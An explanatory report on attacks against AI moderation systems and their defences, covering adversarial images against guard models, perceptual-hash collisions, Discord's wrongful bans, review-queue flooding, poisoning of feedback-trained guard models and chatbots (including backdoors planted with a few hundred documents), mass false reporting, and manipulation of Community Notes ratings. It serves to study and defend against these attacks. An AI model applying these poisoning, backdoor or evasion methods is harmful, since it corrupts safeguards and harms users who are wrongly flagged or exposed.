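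The attack rarely transfers between models, which is its main weakness. Pictures altered to fool one guard model fooled another only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time, because the models convert pictures into numbers differently. Platforms that use an unmodified public model are therefore exposed, but those with a private model are much safer from this attack. Checking flagged pictures with a different model should also catch most of these false positives, though requiring both models to agree would let more real violations through. An attacker who knew both models could also try to fool them together, which the study did not test.

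Ordinary image processing offered limited protection. Compressing the images lowered the attack's success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to 71.2%, and blurring or smoothing them lowered it to between 61.4% and 67.0%. The attacker had not prepared for these steps, so the success rate of an attack designed to withstand them might fall less.

### False matches with known illegal images

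Hash matching finds copies of known illegal images, often by comparing fingerprints called perceptual hashes. According to PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026), which draws on the British regulator Ofcom, software typically makes a perceptual hash by first turning the picture grey and shrinking it. It then divides the picture into squares and gives each one a value based on how bright it is compared with its neighbours. The same picture always produces the same fingerprint. A resized or slightly edited copy produces a similar one, so platforms count fingerprints that differ a little as matches.

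That tolerance also allows false matches. Suppose a platform has a list of one million fingerprints, each made of 64 ones and zeros, and accepts a match if no more than 5 digits differ. An innocent picture with a random fingerprint then has about a 1 in 2 million chance of matching something on the list. If the platform accepts up to 10 differences to catch more edited copies, the chance rises to about 1 in 100. Real fingerprints aren't random, and pictures with simple, regular layouts may match each other much more often, because shrinking removes most of what distinguishes them.

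A collision occurs when two different pictures have the same fingerprint, and an attacker can create one on purpose. In 2021 Apple announced plans to scan iPhone photo libraries for child abuse images using perceptual hashing. Within weeks, outsiders had extracted the fingerprint software, NeuralHash, from Apple's devices and published visibly different pictures with identical fingerprints. They could do this because the software let them test pictures privately. To frame someone, an attacker would also need a fingerprint from the list, which platforms keep secret. Apple's design also included human review and a second fingerprint check on its servers, so a collision on the phone would not have been enough to get someone reported.

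### Discord's wrongful bans

In July 2026 Discord admitted that it had wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts for posting harmless images. This was a malfunction, and nobody has shown that an attacker caused it, but it shows how much harm false positives can do when the steps that follow a flag fail.

Discord flags images by comparing them with known harmful material, according to a company statement quoted in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026). The company acknowledged that this matching produces false positives and said that staff always review flagged content before taking action. The system is meant to pause the account's uploads during the review, but a bug turned the pause into a ban and kept the ban from lifting automatically.

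Discord said it had mistakenly banned around 8,200 accounts from May until the week before its statement, plus 200 over the following weekend. According to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, Discord's technology chief Stanislav Vishnevskiy connected only the 200 or so weekend bans with grid-like images. The other 8,000 or so followed "other benign images". Many reports, however, linked all the bans to pictures of grids, such as chessboards and inventories from the game Minecraft. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) mentions spreadsheets among the harmless uploads.

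It is unclear why grids matched anything. The Hungarian news site Origo, relaying a report by TechCrunch, mentions a theory among users that people had hidden illegal images behind grid patterns and that the system had become sensitive to those patterns. Discord has not confirmed this. If it were true, the false positives would be a side effect of defending against evasion. PetaPixel cites a Reddit user who pointed to perceptual hashing. That fits Discord's description but doesn't establish which method Discord used.

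The bans affected roughly 0.004% of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users, but the consequences for those people could be severe. In *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, Dellinger (2026) describes a user who said they were permanently suspended for child abuse material after posting a Minecraft screenshot. Discord says it has reinstated everyone, but other users dispute this in a note they added to its post on X.

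An attacker with no technical skill could have used such a bug by persuading a target to post a picture of a chessboard. The reports describe no such case, but users were discussing the trigger publicly before Discord announced a fix.

### How wrongful flags fill the queue

In the earlier example, a platform has 1,000,000 posts a day, and the guardian catches 4,500 of 5,000 violations. Suppose an attack raises the share of permitted posts that the guardian wrongly flags from 1% to 2%, and reviewers can handle 15,000 cases a day in random order.

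| | 1% wrongly flagged | 2% wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Permitted posts flagged | 9,950 | 19,900 |
| Violating posts flagged | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Total queue | 14,450 | 24,400 |
| Cases reviewed | 14,450 | 15,000 |
| Violations confirmed | 4,500 | about 2,770 |
| Cases left waiting | 0 | 9,400 |

The guardian still flags 90% of violations, but reviewers now reach only 15,000 of the 24,400 cases, or 61.5%. If the platform hides flagged posts until review, thousands of innocent posts stay hidden. If it leaves them up, about 1,730 flagged violations remain visible. The backlog grows by 9,400 cases a day, so clearing a week's backlog would take more than four days even if no new flags arrived.

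If 80% of altered pictures triggered a wrongful flag, the attack would require about 12,400 of them a day, or 1.2% of the platform's posts. In the scenario that Shi and colleagues describe, ordinary users unknowingly spread the pictures, so one person would not have to post them all.

Reviewing the most confident flags first might not help, since attacks like these are designed to make the guardian confident in the wrong answer. Grouping copies of the same picture would help more. If 10,000 flags came from 100 popular pictures, reviewers could clear them with 100 decisions, although an attacker could respond by making more varied pictures.

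The operator might loosen the filter instead. Suppose this brings wrongful flags back to 1% but lowers the share of violations caught to 75%. Reviewers would then receive 13,700 cases, check all of them and confirm 3,750 violations, nearly 1,000 more than with the flooded queue. That could be a sensible choice under pressure, but the guardian would now miss 1,250 violations a day instead of 500, which may have been the attacker's goal.

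### Delaying, reversing and limiting wrongful penalties

Having a person confirm each penalty should work well against altered pictures, because the changes that mislead the guardian don't alter what a person sees. It doesn't stop a flood of flags, though. Checking 24,400 flags at a minute each would take about 407 hours of work each day. Some content also can't stay visible until someone is free to review it. A platform can hide a suspected child abuse image immediately but wait for a person's decision before banning the account. Requiring human confirmation only for account penalties would also reduce the number of cases to review.

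Discord's policy already included human review, but the bug imposed the ban without waiting for a decision. It then stopped the system from lifting the ban automatically. A platform can guard against the second failure by making restrictions expire unless a reviewer confirms them. A broken release mechanism would then keep users banned for a few days rather than up to two months. But an attacker could flood the review queue until restrictions on real offenders expired too. The platform could extend restrictions in the most dangerous categories, but wrongful accusations do the most harm in those same categories.

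Reversible measures limit the damage only if the reversal comes soon enough. A one-day pause on uploads is a nuisance for most people, but it can silence a campaigner on the day of a vote. Restoring an account also can't fully undo the harm from an accusation other members have already heard.

Operators can address attacks on particular people or subjects by setting a separate error budget for each, which is the highest rate of wrongful flags they will tolerate before stepping in. Suppose a minority community writes 10,000 of the platform's permitted posts each day, and an attack raises its wrongful-flag rate from 1% to 20%. The community would receive 2,000 wrongful flags a day instead of 100, but the rate for the whole platform would rise only from 1% to about 1.2%. If the community had its own 2% budget, its rate would exceed that budget and alert the operator immediately. A separate budget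 would also have exposed the kind of error that affected Arabic posts on Meta's platforms.

Small increases are harder to detect. In a sample of 500 permitted posts, a 1% error rate produces about five wrongful flags and a 2% rate about ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The operator also needs people to label the sample and a way to decide which posts belong to the group, and that decision may involve sensitive personal data. Budgets by topic reduce the need for such data because the operator can sort posts by subject without recording anyone's ethnicity or religion.

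If the operator sets the guardian to become more lenient towards a group or topic whenever the budget is exceeded, an attacker could trigger wrongful flags to get that leniency and then post real violations. Pausing automatic penalties and sending the cases to reviewers would be safer, provided the platform has set aside reviewers whose time can't be used up by a flood of cases elsewhere.

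## What happens when a guardian learns from feedback that attackers supply?

An attacker who disguises a post or argues with a guardian has to do it again for the next post. But if the guardian learns from its users, a false label that the attacker adds to the training data can change decisions about posts the attacker has never seen, including posts that other people write months later.

### How false labels reach the training data

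A guardian that learns from feedback goes through a loop:

1. The guardian passes or flags posts.
2. People respond. Readers report what it missed, posters appeal, email users mark messages as "not spam", and moderators confirm or reverse its decisions.
3. The operator turns some of these responses into labelled examples.
4. Training software updates the guardian on the new examples, usually together with older ones.
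5. The new version takes over, and people respond to its decisions in turn.

Operators need a loop like this because a guardian trained in January has no examples of a code word that appears in June. An attacker can take part in step 2 like any other user, without access to the model or the training software.

Training changes the model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that grows as its predictions get further from the labels. If a share *e* of the examples comes from attackers, the software in effect minimises

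L(θ) = (1 − e) × L_honest(θ) + e × L_attacker(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, and the two losses on the right are averages, one over the honest examples and the other over the attacker's. The software has no record of which examples are the attacker's, so it averages over all of them. With 21 false labels among 100,000, *e* is 0.021%, which seems too small to matter.

But the labels that matter most for a phrase are the ones on posts containing it. Suppose the supplement seller uses a phrase that occurs in only 20 honest examples, all correctly labelled as advertising. If the seller gets 21 more examples with that phrase labelled as acceptable, 51% of the labels on posts containing it are false. A model that has to judge by the phrase alone, trained with the usual loss for probabilities, will learn to give those posts a 49% probability of being advertising (20 ÷ 41). The other 99,959 examples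 don't change this estimate because they don't contain the phrase.

The seller may not need a majority. If the platform removes posts that score above 0.70, nine false labels are enough, because they lower the score to 20 ÷ 29, or 0.69. Smearing a harmless phrase takes more false labels. If the phrase has 20 honest labels, an attacker would need 47 false ones to make the guardian remove posts containing it at the same threshold.

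Real models don't learn each phrase separately. The rest of the post also affects the score, and a language model has already learned a good deal about what words mean before it is trained to moderate. Both may protect it from a handful of false labels. But because what a model learns about one phrase affects how it scores others, the effect of false labels can also spread to wording the attacker never used. The example shows why the overall share of false labels is a poor measure of danger, but it can't be used to estimate how many labels a real attack would take.

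### What happened to Tay and Gmail

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known case of users corrupting a system designed to learn from them, though it was a chatbot, not a guardian. Microsoft launched it on Twitter in March 2016 for people aged 18 to 24. According to the BBC's *Tay*, the company deactivated it within 24 hours, after it had begun posting racist messages and Holocaust denial. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

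Lee did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reports a common belief that Tay repeated phrases on request and also learned them. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016) attributes some of the tweets to such requests and describes others as Tay's own. Repeating a phrase requires no learning, and Tay's own offensive tweets may have come from what users taught it or from the material Microsoft started it with. Tay therefore shows that a group of users can get a public system to produce abuse within a day, in a way its developers had not foreseen, but it is weak evidence that false feedback changed a model.

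The Gmail case is closer to moderation. Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as not spam, to shift the boundary that Gmail's filter had learned. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

His account shows that real attackers tried this repeatedly and at scale, but not that they succeeded, because he gives no figure for how many false reports entered the training data or how much spam got through afterwards. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so an attacker who shifted one classifier would still have had to get past the others. And a company describing its own defences has little reason to publicise the attempts that worked. The measurements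 of how much such attacks achieve come from laboratory experiments.

### Poisoning a guard model that learns from caught attacks

Some developers want guard models to learn very quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) note that no defence stops every attempt to get harmful answers out of a chatbot, so they propose catching new attacks soon after they appear. A language model writes many variants of each caught attack, because one example would teach the guard model little about related attacks. The guard model then trains on the variants along with harmless requests.

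In tests with three chatbots, retraining the guard model on one example of each of six kinds of attack reduced the attacks' success rate by an average of 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds and 93.6% for altered versions. The retraining hardly increased refusals of ordinary requests. Generating more variants from each example improved the defence greatly, but that benefit depends on the example being genuine.

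Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a guardian learns from feedback that attackers supply in *Rapid Poison*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They replicated the feedback loop using Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. The training set had 6,000 examples: 3,000 harmless requests from real chatbot users and 3,000 variants that a language model had written from 900 caught attacks. The attacker could only submit attacks, each of which had to pass as real, and could not alter the harmless examples or change any label.

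About 18 poisoned submissions were enough to teach the guard model to treat a kind of harmless text, chosen by the attacker, as a sign of danger. Each submission expanded into about three training examples, which together made up roughly 1% of the 6,000 examples. They placed the harmless text among the examples labelled unsafe.

When the attacker chose a format, the retrained model wrongly flagged 100% of harmless exam questions written as multiple choice, 100% of those in three common data formats, and 91% of those in plain text. Without the poisoning, the rate was close to zero. The results were similar on a second set of questions not used in the attack, so the model had apparently learned to flag the format rather than the particular questions.

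When an attacker targeted a subject, the model wrongly flagged 98% of harmless requests about professional law, 96% about econometrics, 75% about international law, 73% about machine learning and 47% about school biology. The false-positive rate averaged 77.8% on the targeted subjects and 4.7% on others. Attackers could also target a name. After one such attack, the model flagged at least 95% of harmless requests that mentioned ChatGPT but no more than 19% of those that mentioned a competing chatbot.

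These results fit the local-majority example. The 3,000 harmless requests probably included few legal exam questions, so some 60 poisoned examples could easily outnumber them. The attack was much less predictable when it targeted ordinary requests in general. The paper's introduction reports a false-positive rate of up to 88% with 1% of the data poisoned, but a results chart shows 39% to 50% with 5% poisoned.

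Huang and colleagues also induced misses, with the poisoned model passing up to 96% of harmful requests that it should have caught.

Huang and colleagues ran these experiments on a laboratory replica. They write that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in its production safeguards, but they did not attack Anthropic's system or any other deployed one. A company's feedback loop may have far more training data, human checks on submissions and several other layers of protection. The tests on academic subjects also used questions from the same exam collection as the poisoned data, so real posts about law might trigger fewer false flags.

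An operator would also notice some versions of the attack. On a platform with 995,000 permitted posts a day, a false-positive rate of 4.7% on untargeted subjects would mean about 46,800 wrongful flags, compared with 9,950 at the 1% rate in the earlier examples. The format attacks were narrower and would be harder to spot. Poisoning against multiple-choice questions spilled over to other formats at rates of up to 29%, and poisoning against one of the three data formats produced rates of up to 12% on multiple choice. The attacks on the other two data formats had almost no effect on anything else.

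### One user's votes

Many chatbot developers also train their models on users' votes on answers. This training, called preference tuning, makes a model more likely to produce answers that people rated highly and less likely to produce those they rated badly. Developers have tended to consider this safe, partly because one user's votes should be far outnumbered by everyone else's, and partly because users can only vote on what the model writes.

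In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions on open models with 7 billion parameters. They first gave the attacker privileged access to write false answers directly into the training data, which sets an upper bound on what an ordinary user's votes might achieve. They then simulated an ordinary user, who chose the prompts but could vote only on answers the model produced itself. In the standard set-up, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples.

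| What the attacker wanted | Access | False or insecure option chosen | Open-ended answers affected |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Belief in an invented creature | Privileged | 97% | 93% |
| Belief in an invented creature | Ordinary user | 51–65%, up from 5% | No lasting effect in the main tests |
| Belief in false financial news | Ordinary user | 81%, up from 34% | No lasting effect in the main tests |
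| Insecure computer code | Ordinary user | 53% | 60% |

The third column covers questions with two possible answers, one true or safe and one that the attacker wanted. On these, an ordinary user shifted the model's answers substantially. When the model answered in its own words, it usually described the creature and the financial news as it had before. In a preliminary test, false statements appeared in 16% of open-ended answers only once the user supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 examples. Insecure code was the exception, perhaps because the model could already write it and only had to produce it more often.

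The effect also depended heavily on the training method. Most of the tests used a method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. With another common method, which compares pairs of answers, the effect was only 11% on two-answer questions and 5% on open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call the two methods comparable, but judging by these figures, the second seems much harder to poison in this way.

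None of these tests involved a moderator, so the percentages don't carry over. But choosing between two answers is closer to a moderator's task than writing an essay is, since a guardian usually picks one of a few labels. Attacking a guardian may also be easier in one respect, because the attacker can endorse the wrong decisions it already makes on doubtful posts, whereas the chatbot user had to get the model to produce a false claim before upvoting it. A person who keeps confirming lenient decisions on borderline advertisements could make leniency more common, much as the votes made insecure code more common. Persuading the guardian that an obvious threat is acceptable would probably be harder.

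The poisoned chatbots did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so a developer who looked only at that test would have approved them. With privileged access, for example, the score went from 63.2% to 62.9%. This result applies to almost any system that learns from feedback.

### Does more honest data dilute the poison?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the damage depends more on the number of false examples than on their share of the training data. This suggests that a large platform can't rely on its size for protection. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish only when the input contained a particular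 signal. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of their training text. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attacker needed. Hillel and colleagues saw something similar with votes. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the attack still had a 73% success rate on false financial news.

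The local-majority example suggests why. A backdoor's signal occurs in no honest text, so the attacker supplies every example that contains it, no matter how much clean text there is. The same reasoning limits what the finding implies for moderation. If a platform grows tenfold and the honest labels on a phrase grow from 20 to 200, the attacker needs 201 false labels for a majority instead of 21. Extra honest data therefore dilutes poison on subjects that honest people write about, but dilutes it very little for a new code word or a small community's dialect.

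Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors, and the one they tracked through continued training on clean data slowly weakened. They did not test whether backdoors planted early in training survive the later safety training that commercial models receive. The figure of "a few hundred examples" is a reasonable warning against relying on size, but operators can't apply it to ordinary moderation labels.

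### Checking submissions

An operator can try to remove false examples before training. Huang and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. One was a language model that inspected each submission before the loop generated variants from it. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions overall and 24.1% of the hardest type, and it wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At the overall rate, an attacker would need about 175 submissions to get 18 through. That would be difficult for one person but fairly easy for an organised group, unless the operator also treats a run of rejected submissions as a warning.

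Repairing poisoned submissions worked badly. After detection, the cleaning step deleted everything in 35% of them and left remnants of the attack in 56%. Discarding suspicious submissions would be safer, but the guardian then couldn't learn anything useful from them.

The other defence replaced the model that writes the variants with one trained to resist manipulation by its input. In the test on professional law, this reduced the false-positive rate from 98% to 0%. However, Huang and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to the new model, and they expect a determined attacker to do better. A model specialised in rewriting text might also be harder to manipulate, but they suspect it would write less useful variants.

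Human checks work better on ordinary moderation labels, because a reviewer can read the post and compare it with the rule. But random checks are inefficient. If reviewers recheck 1% of 100,000 labels, the chance that they see any of the 21 false ones is about 19%, and a single wrong label looks like an honest mistake. An operator could instead have them check phrases that have few labels or whose balance of labels has recently changed. Reading all 41 labels on the seller's phrase would take less than an hour and make the pattern obvious.

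Alternatively, an operator can use public feedback only to choose which posts trusted reviewers will label. A false "not spam" report then sends the post to a reviewer instead of becoming a label. Attackers can still influence which posts the guardian learns from and waste reviewers' time. Borderline posts also remain a problem, since a reviewer may sincerely accept the lenient reading the attacker is promoting.

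### Limiting each source

Bursztein recommends preventing a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large fraction of the training data. An operator can cap how many examples each user contributes or give less weight to each additional report from the same user. This would have stopped the lone user in *LLM Hypnosis*, who supplied 200 of the 2,000 examples.

The cap has to apply to each topic as well as to the whole dataset. An account that supplies 21 of 100,000 labels is far below any sensible overall limit, even if those 21 are most of the evidence about one phrase. With a cap of three labels per account on any phrase, the seller would need seven accounts to supply the same 21 labels. That may deter an amateur, but Bursztein notes that such limits are a major reason people trade accounts and internet addresses on black markets.

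Caps also restrict honest people. In a small community, two volunteers may make most moderation decisions and know the rules better than anyone. Giving their labels no more weight than a new account's would make the guardian worse and might make poisoning easier. An operator can exempt trusted reviewers, but their accounts then become far more valuable for an attacker to steal.

Seven accounts acting together may still leave a trace. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests recording who gives feedback, when and how fast, and looking for sudden changes in the ratings. Bursts of feedback, feedback at fixed intervals and a surge of identical ratings from one region can all be signs of automated accounts. The paper doesn't test this monitoring. It could miss a patient attacker who spreads 21 reports over a month, and it could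 raise a false alarm when a news event leads thousands of honest people to report the same thing within an hour.

### Testing the new version

A trusted test set is a collection of reliably labeled posts that every new version must judge correctly before release. Bursztein calls this a golden dataset and recommends including both known attacks and normal content. It would catch a broad shift, such as a spam filter suddenly accepting common scams.

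A test set can easily miss a narrow shift in a model's behavior. If a phrase occurs in one post in 10,000, a random test set of 5,000 posts has a 61% chance of not containing it. The poisoned model that flagged 98% of harmless legal questions could pass a test with no questions about law. Operators can add posts about rare subjects and from small communities to the test set, but they have to guess which ones an attacker will choose.

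The test posts must also come from a source the attacker can't influence. Huang and colleagues used a held-out set to decide when to stop training, and required at least 90% accuracy on each kind of attack. But that set included poisoned examples, so the model scored higher if it learned the poison. Even a trusted set needs updating when the rules change, because a new version of the model that correctly applies the new rule will fail a test based on the old rule.

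### Staged release and rollback

An operator can run the new version silently on live traffic and compare its decisions with those of the current one. Bursztein calls this a dark launch. The operator might then let the new version decide for a small share of users. Testing on live traffic covers subjects that nobody thought to put in the test set, and it works well against smearing. If a rival has poisoned the guardian against a community's ordinary posts, the community will keep posting during the trial and the new flags will show up.

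Whitewashing is harder to catch by comparing versions in a trial, because the seller can avoid the phrase until the new version is in full use. The trial then contains nothing that the two versions would treat differently. When their decisions do differ, someone still has to work out why, since retraining is meant to change some decisions. If each update shifts the boundary only slightly, every comparison with the previous version will look normal. Comparing with a version from a year ago would reveal more of the drift, but it would also pick up a year of legitimate changes.

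If the operator discovers poisoning after release, restoring an earlier version can stop the damage quickly. This requires a copy of that version and some idea of when the false labels started to arrive. It doesn't remove those labels, so the next round of training will bring the problem back unless the operator has recorded where each label came from and can delete the attacker's. It also doesn't reverse penalties the poisoned guardian has already imposed.

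Rolling back a guardian that retrains on newly caught attacks also removes its ability to recognise the genuine attacks it has learned from since the earlier version. The platform is exposed to those attacks again until someone has cleaned the data and trained a replacement.

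## Can coordinated groups steer moderation through reports and votes?

Poisoned feedback changes an AI moderator's decisions only after the moderator has learned from it. Reports and votes can also affect a decision directly, often within minutes, and submitting them takes no technical skill.

### What a report does to a decision

On some platforms, a report only triggers a review, in which a guardian or a person judges the content. A false report doesn't inform that judgment, but it can trigger another review. If a reviewer wrongly removes 1% of permitted posts and the platform combines fifty reports into one review, a permitted post has a 1% chance of being removed. If every report starts a new review and the errors are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. The higher figure fits a queue shared by many human reviewers better than it fits a single guardian, which would mostly repeat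 its first answer when rereading the same post. Mass reports also lengthen that queue, whatever the reviewers decide.

Other platforms treat reports as evidence. Suppose 0.5% of posts break the rules, and readers are ten times as likely to report a violating post as a permitted one. The odds of a violation start at 1 to 199, and each independent report multiplies them by ten. After three reports, the odds are about 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. This holds only if the reporters decide separately and respond to the content. Three accounts run by a rival would have reported the post whatever it contained, so their reports should leave the odds at 1 to 199.

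Some systems hide a post automatically once it receives a set number of reports, such as five. An attacker with five accounts can then hide any post until someone reviews it. A small forum may accept that risk because the rule also hides real abuse while its volunteer moderators are asleep.

### Networks that platforms have removed

Meta's threat report of December 2021 describes a network in Vietnam that targeted activists and other critics of the government. Its members filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against their targets. They mainly used real and duplicate accounts, but many also ran fake accounts that posed as a target so they could report the target's real account as the impostor. In April 2022 Meta described about 200 accounts in Russia that had falsely reported people, mostly in Ukraine and Russia, for hate speech, bullying and inauthenticity. The members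 coordinated in a Facebook group supposedly about cooking.

These reports show that organised groups file false complaints on a large scale, but not how often these attacks succeed. To calculate that, an outsider would need to know how many complaints led to a wrongful penalty and how many targets Meta later restored. The reports also cover only networks that Meta detected and chose to describe, so they can't show how common the practice is.

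Academic researchers have trouble filling this gap because platforms keep their report logs private. They often rely on people who believe they were targeted, who can see the penalty but not the reports behind it. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* describes design workshops with 18 people, including moderators, specialists in online hate and people who regretted abuse they had sent. Participants foresaw some users manipulating the underlying models to make harm worse. They were discussing an imagined keyboard that warns people as they type, so their concern applies to false reports only by analogy.

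### How Community Notes counts votes

Much more is known about Community Notes, the system X uses to add context to misleading posts, because X publishes the code and ratings. Contributors propose short notes, and other contributors rate each one helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm then selects which notes all users see. Manipulated ratings can keep a correction off a false post or attach a misleading note to an accurate one, but they can't remove a post.

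The algorithm tries to separate a note's quality from its political appeal. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the formula, in which a helpful rating counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater tendency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

Rater tendency is how generously someone usually rates notes. The algorithm infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, and chooses all the values together so that its predictions fit the actual ratings. Under the basic rule in the June 2025 code, X shows a note only if its quality is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), X's own account of the system in June 2026, adds that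 a note effectively needs ten ratings to qualify.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. If ten raters at +1 call a note helpful (a rating of 1), quality and viewpoint must explain the remaining 0.8. The algorithm penalises large values, and penalises quality five times as heavily as viewpoint, so it assigns about 0.13 to quality and 0.65 to viewpoint, and the note stays hidden. If five raters on each side call the note helpful instead, viewpoint can't explain the agreement, and quality comes out at 0.7 or higher.

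The same feature weakens one-sided attacks, such as one in which eight attackers rate the second note unhelpful. The table leaves out the penalties on large values, which would lower the quality figures somewhat.

| Apparent viewpoint of the eight attackers | Note quality | Note viewpoint | Shown? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No attack | 0.80 | 0 | Yes |
| All at +1 | 0.49 | −0.31 | Yes |
| Four at +1, four at −1 | 0.36 | 0 | No |
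| All at 0 | 0.36 | 0 | No |

A plain average of the ratings would be the same in all three attacks. The formula does better in the first attack because the raters at −1 still like the note, so it attributes part of the negative ratings to a difference in viewpoint. Attackers would need 20 ratings to hide the note if they all appeared to be at +1, but only seven if they appeared neutral.

Attackers can therefore gain a lot by faking a viewpoint. To look like a member of the other side, an account has to rate many notes as that side does, which takes work and supports notes the attacker dislikes. A new account may look neutral without any pretense. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the Community Notes algorithm keeps its estimates of new raters' viewpoints close to zero until it has enough ratings to place them. They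 call this a vulnerability but also a strength, because the estimates would otherwise be unstable.

To rate Community Notes on X, a contributor needs an account that has been active for at least six months, a verified phone number and no recent violations, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026). These rules stop someone from voting with newly created accounts, but not with accounts prepared well in advance.

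### How many bad raters does it take?

Truong and colleagues ran X's code on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were truly helpful. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed among raters and notes much as they are on X. Even with no attackers and no polarisation among raters, the algorithm left roughly 30% to 40% of helpful notes unpublished.

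They then added raters who marked down notes that deserved publication. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, without coordinating, the system published only unhelpful notes. Raters who attacked only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of the total to suppress all the helpful notes on that side, and they left the other side's notes untouched.

The algorithm drops raters who agree with its final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. This filter removed most bad raters when they were fairly rare. Once they made up more than about 12% of raters, they changed the final decisions, so the filter no longer identified them as the ones who disagreed.

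Polarisation made the attack easier. Attackers needed between 5% and 19% of raters to suppress 90% of the targeted notes, depending on how divided the raters were and whether they preferred to rate notes from their own side or the other. X had about 1.15 million raters in the dataset that Truong and colleagues used for calibration, so those shares would be roughly 58,000 and 219,000 accounts. An operation that large would suppress one side's notes across the whole system. The simulated attackers rated notes at random, but a real group could concentrate on a single note, and a few dozen accounts might then be enough.

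Goyal and colleagues tested this more focused kind of attack by adding false ratings to real data from the six months before the 2024 US election. They formed 100 groups of 10 to 80 raters. Each group gave the lowest rating to highly rated notes from the opposite side that already had at least 200 ratings. Under the team's version of the existing formula, groups of 80 moved the targeted notes' scores by about 0.57 standard deviations. This is a substantial shift, but the test did not measure how many notes would have disappeared.

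### What the real ratings show

A small number of people already have great influence over which Community Notes become visible. Nudo and colleagues analysed about 184 million ratings from 2021 to 2025 and found that 20% of raters supplied about 80% of them. The most active raters were also the most polarised. When they reran X's algorithm without the ten most active raters, about 3% of the notes that had been visible (4,587 of 152,565) no longer were.

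The study does not show that those ten people acted in bad faith. Removing a large number of ratings from anyone would push some borderline notes below the threshold, so part of the 3% may reflect the loss of data rather than the raters' views. But the result means that an attacker could gain a lot of influence by taking over a few very active accounts.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that notes X displayed and later withdrew had more polarised ratings than notes that stayed up. The withdrawn notes' estimated helpfulness rose the most when the researchers left out raters they classed as dissimilar. An organised campaign to bring down a note would produce that pattern, but so would sincere opponents who arrived after the note became visible.

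### AI writers that respond to ratings

Miller and colleagues report that X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026, while people's ratings still decided which notes appeared. The AI writer monitors ratings as they arrive and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed. A group that immediately rated a note unhelpful might get it withdrawn before most raters had seen it, which would be easier than outvoting them. This risk is inferred from the system's design rather than from a documented attack.

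In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, in which its Grok model drafts a note and revises it in response to ratings and written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions written up to 5 May. Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1.2% of those expressing a value judgment. It therefore resisted plain opinion fairly well, but a false suggestion presented as criticism of a source would resemble the kind it adopted most often.

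Notes generally improved over successive versions. Among 285 revisions that adopted at least one suggestion, notes improved less when a suggestion came from an ideologically extreme rater and more when one came from a very active rater. De and colleagues didn't test malicious suggestions, and a smaller improvement is not evidence of sabotage. The low turnout is more worrying, because a collaborative note had a median of five raters across all its versions, compared with 23 for notes written by people. Two or three accounts acting together could therefore supply much of the feedback. They would still struggle to get the note published, since only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status.

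### How many false reports can one account file?

A platform that tracks accuracy will eventually stop trusting an account that files false reports, but the account can file some before that happens. The two-thirds rule in Community Notes gives a simple estimate of how many. A rater with 20 ratings that match the final decisions can add 10 that don't and still be at two-thirds, but an eleventh takes the account below the limit. The rater can therefore submit one false rating for every two honest ones. A false rating that changes the decision doesn't count against the rater, because it then counts as a match.

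Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, derive a more formal limit for online markets. It applies to the share of false reports that a system records, not to the number one person can file before exposure. In their model, clients repeatedly buy a service from the same provider:

1. After each transaction, the provider can admit that the service was bad and refund the client.
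2. If the provider claims that the service was good, the client reports on its quality.
3. If the client disagrees, one of them must be lying. The system penalises both: the provider's reputation suffers and the client pays a small fine.

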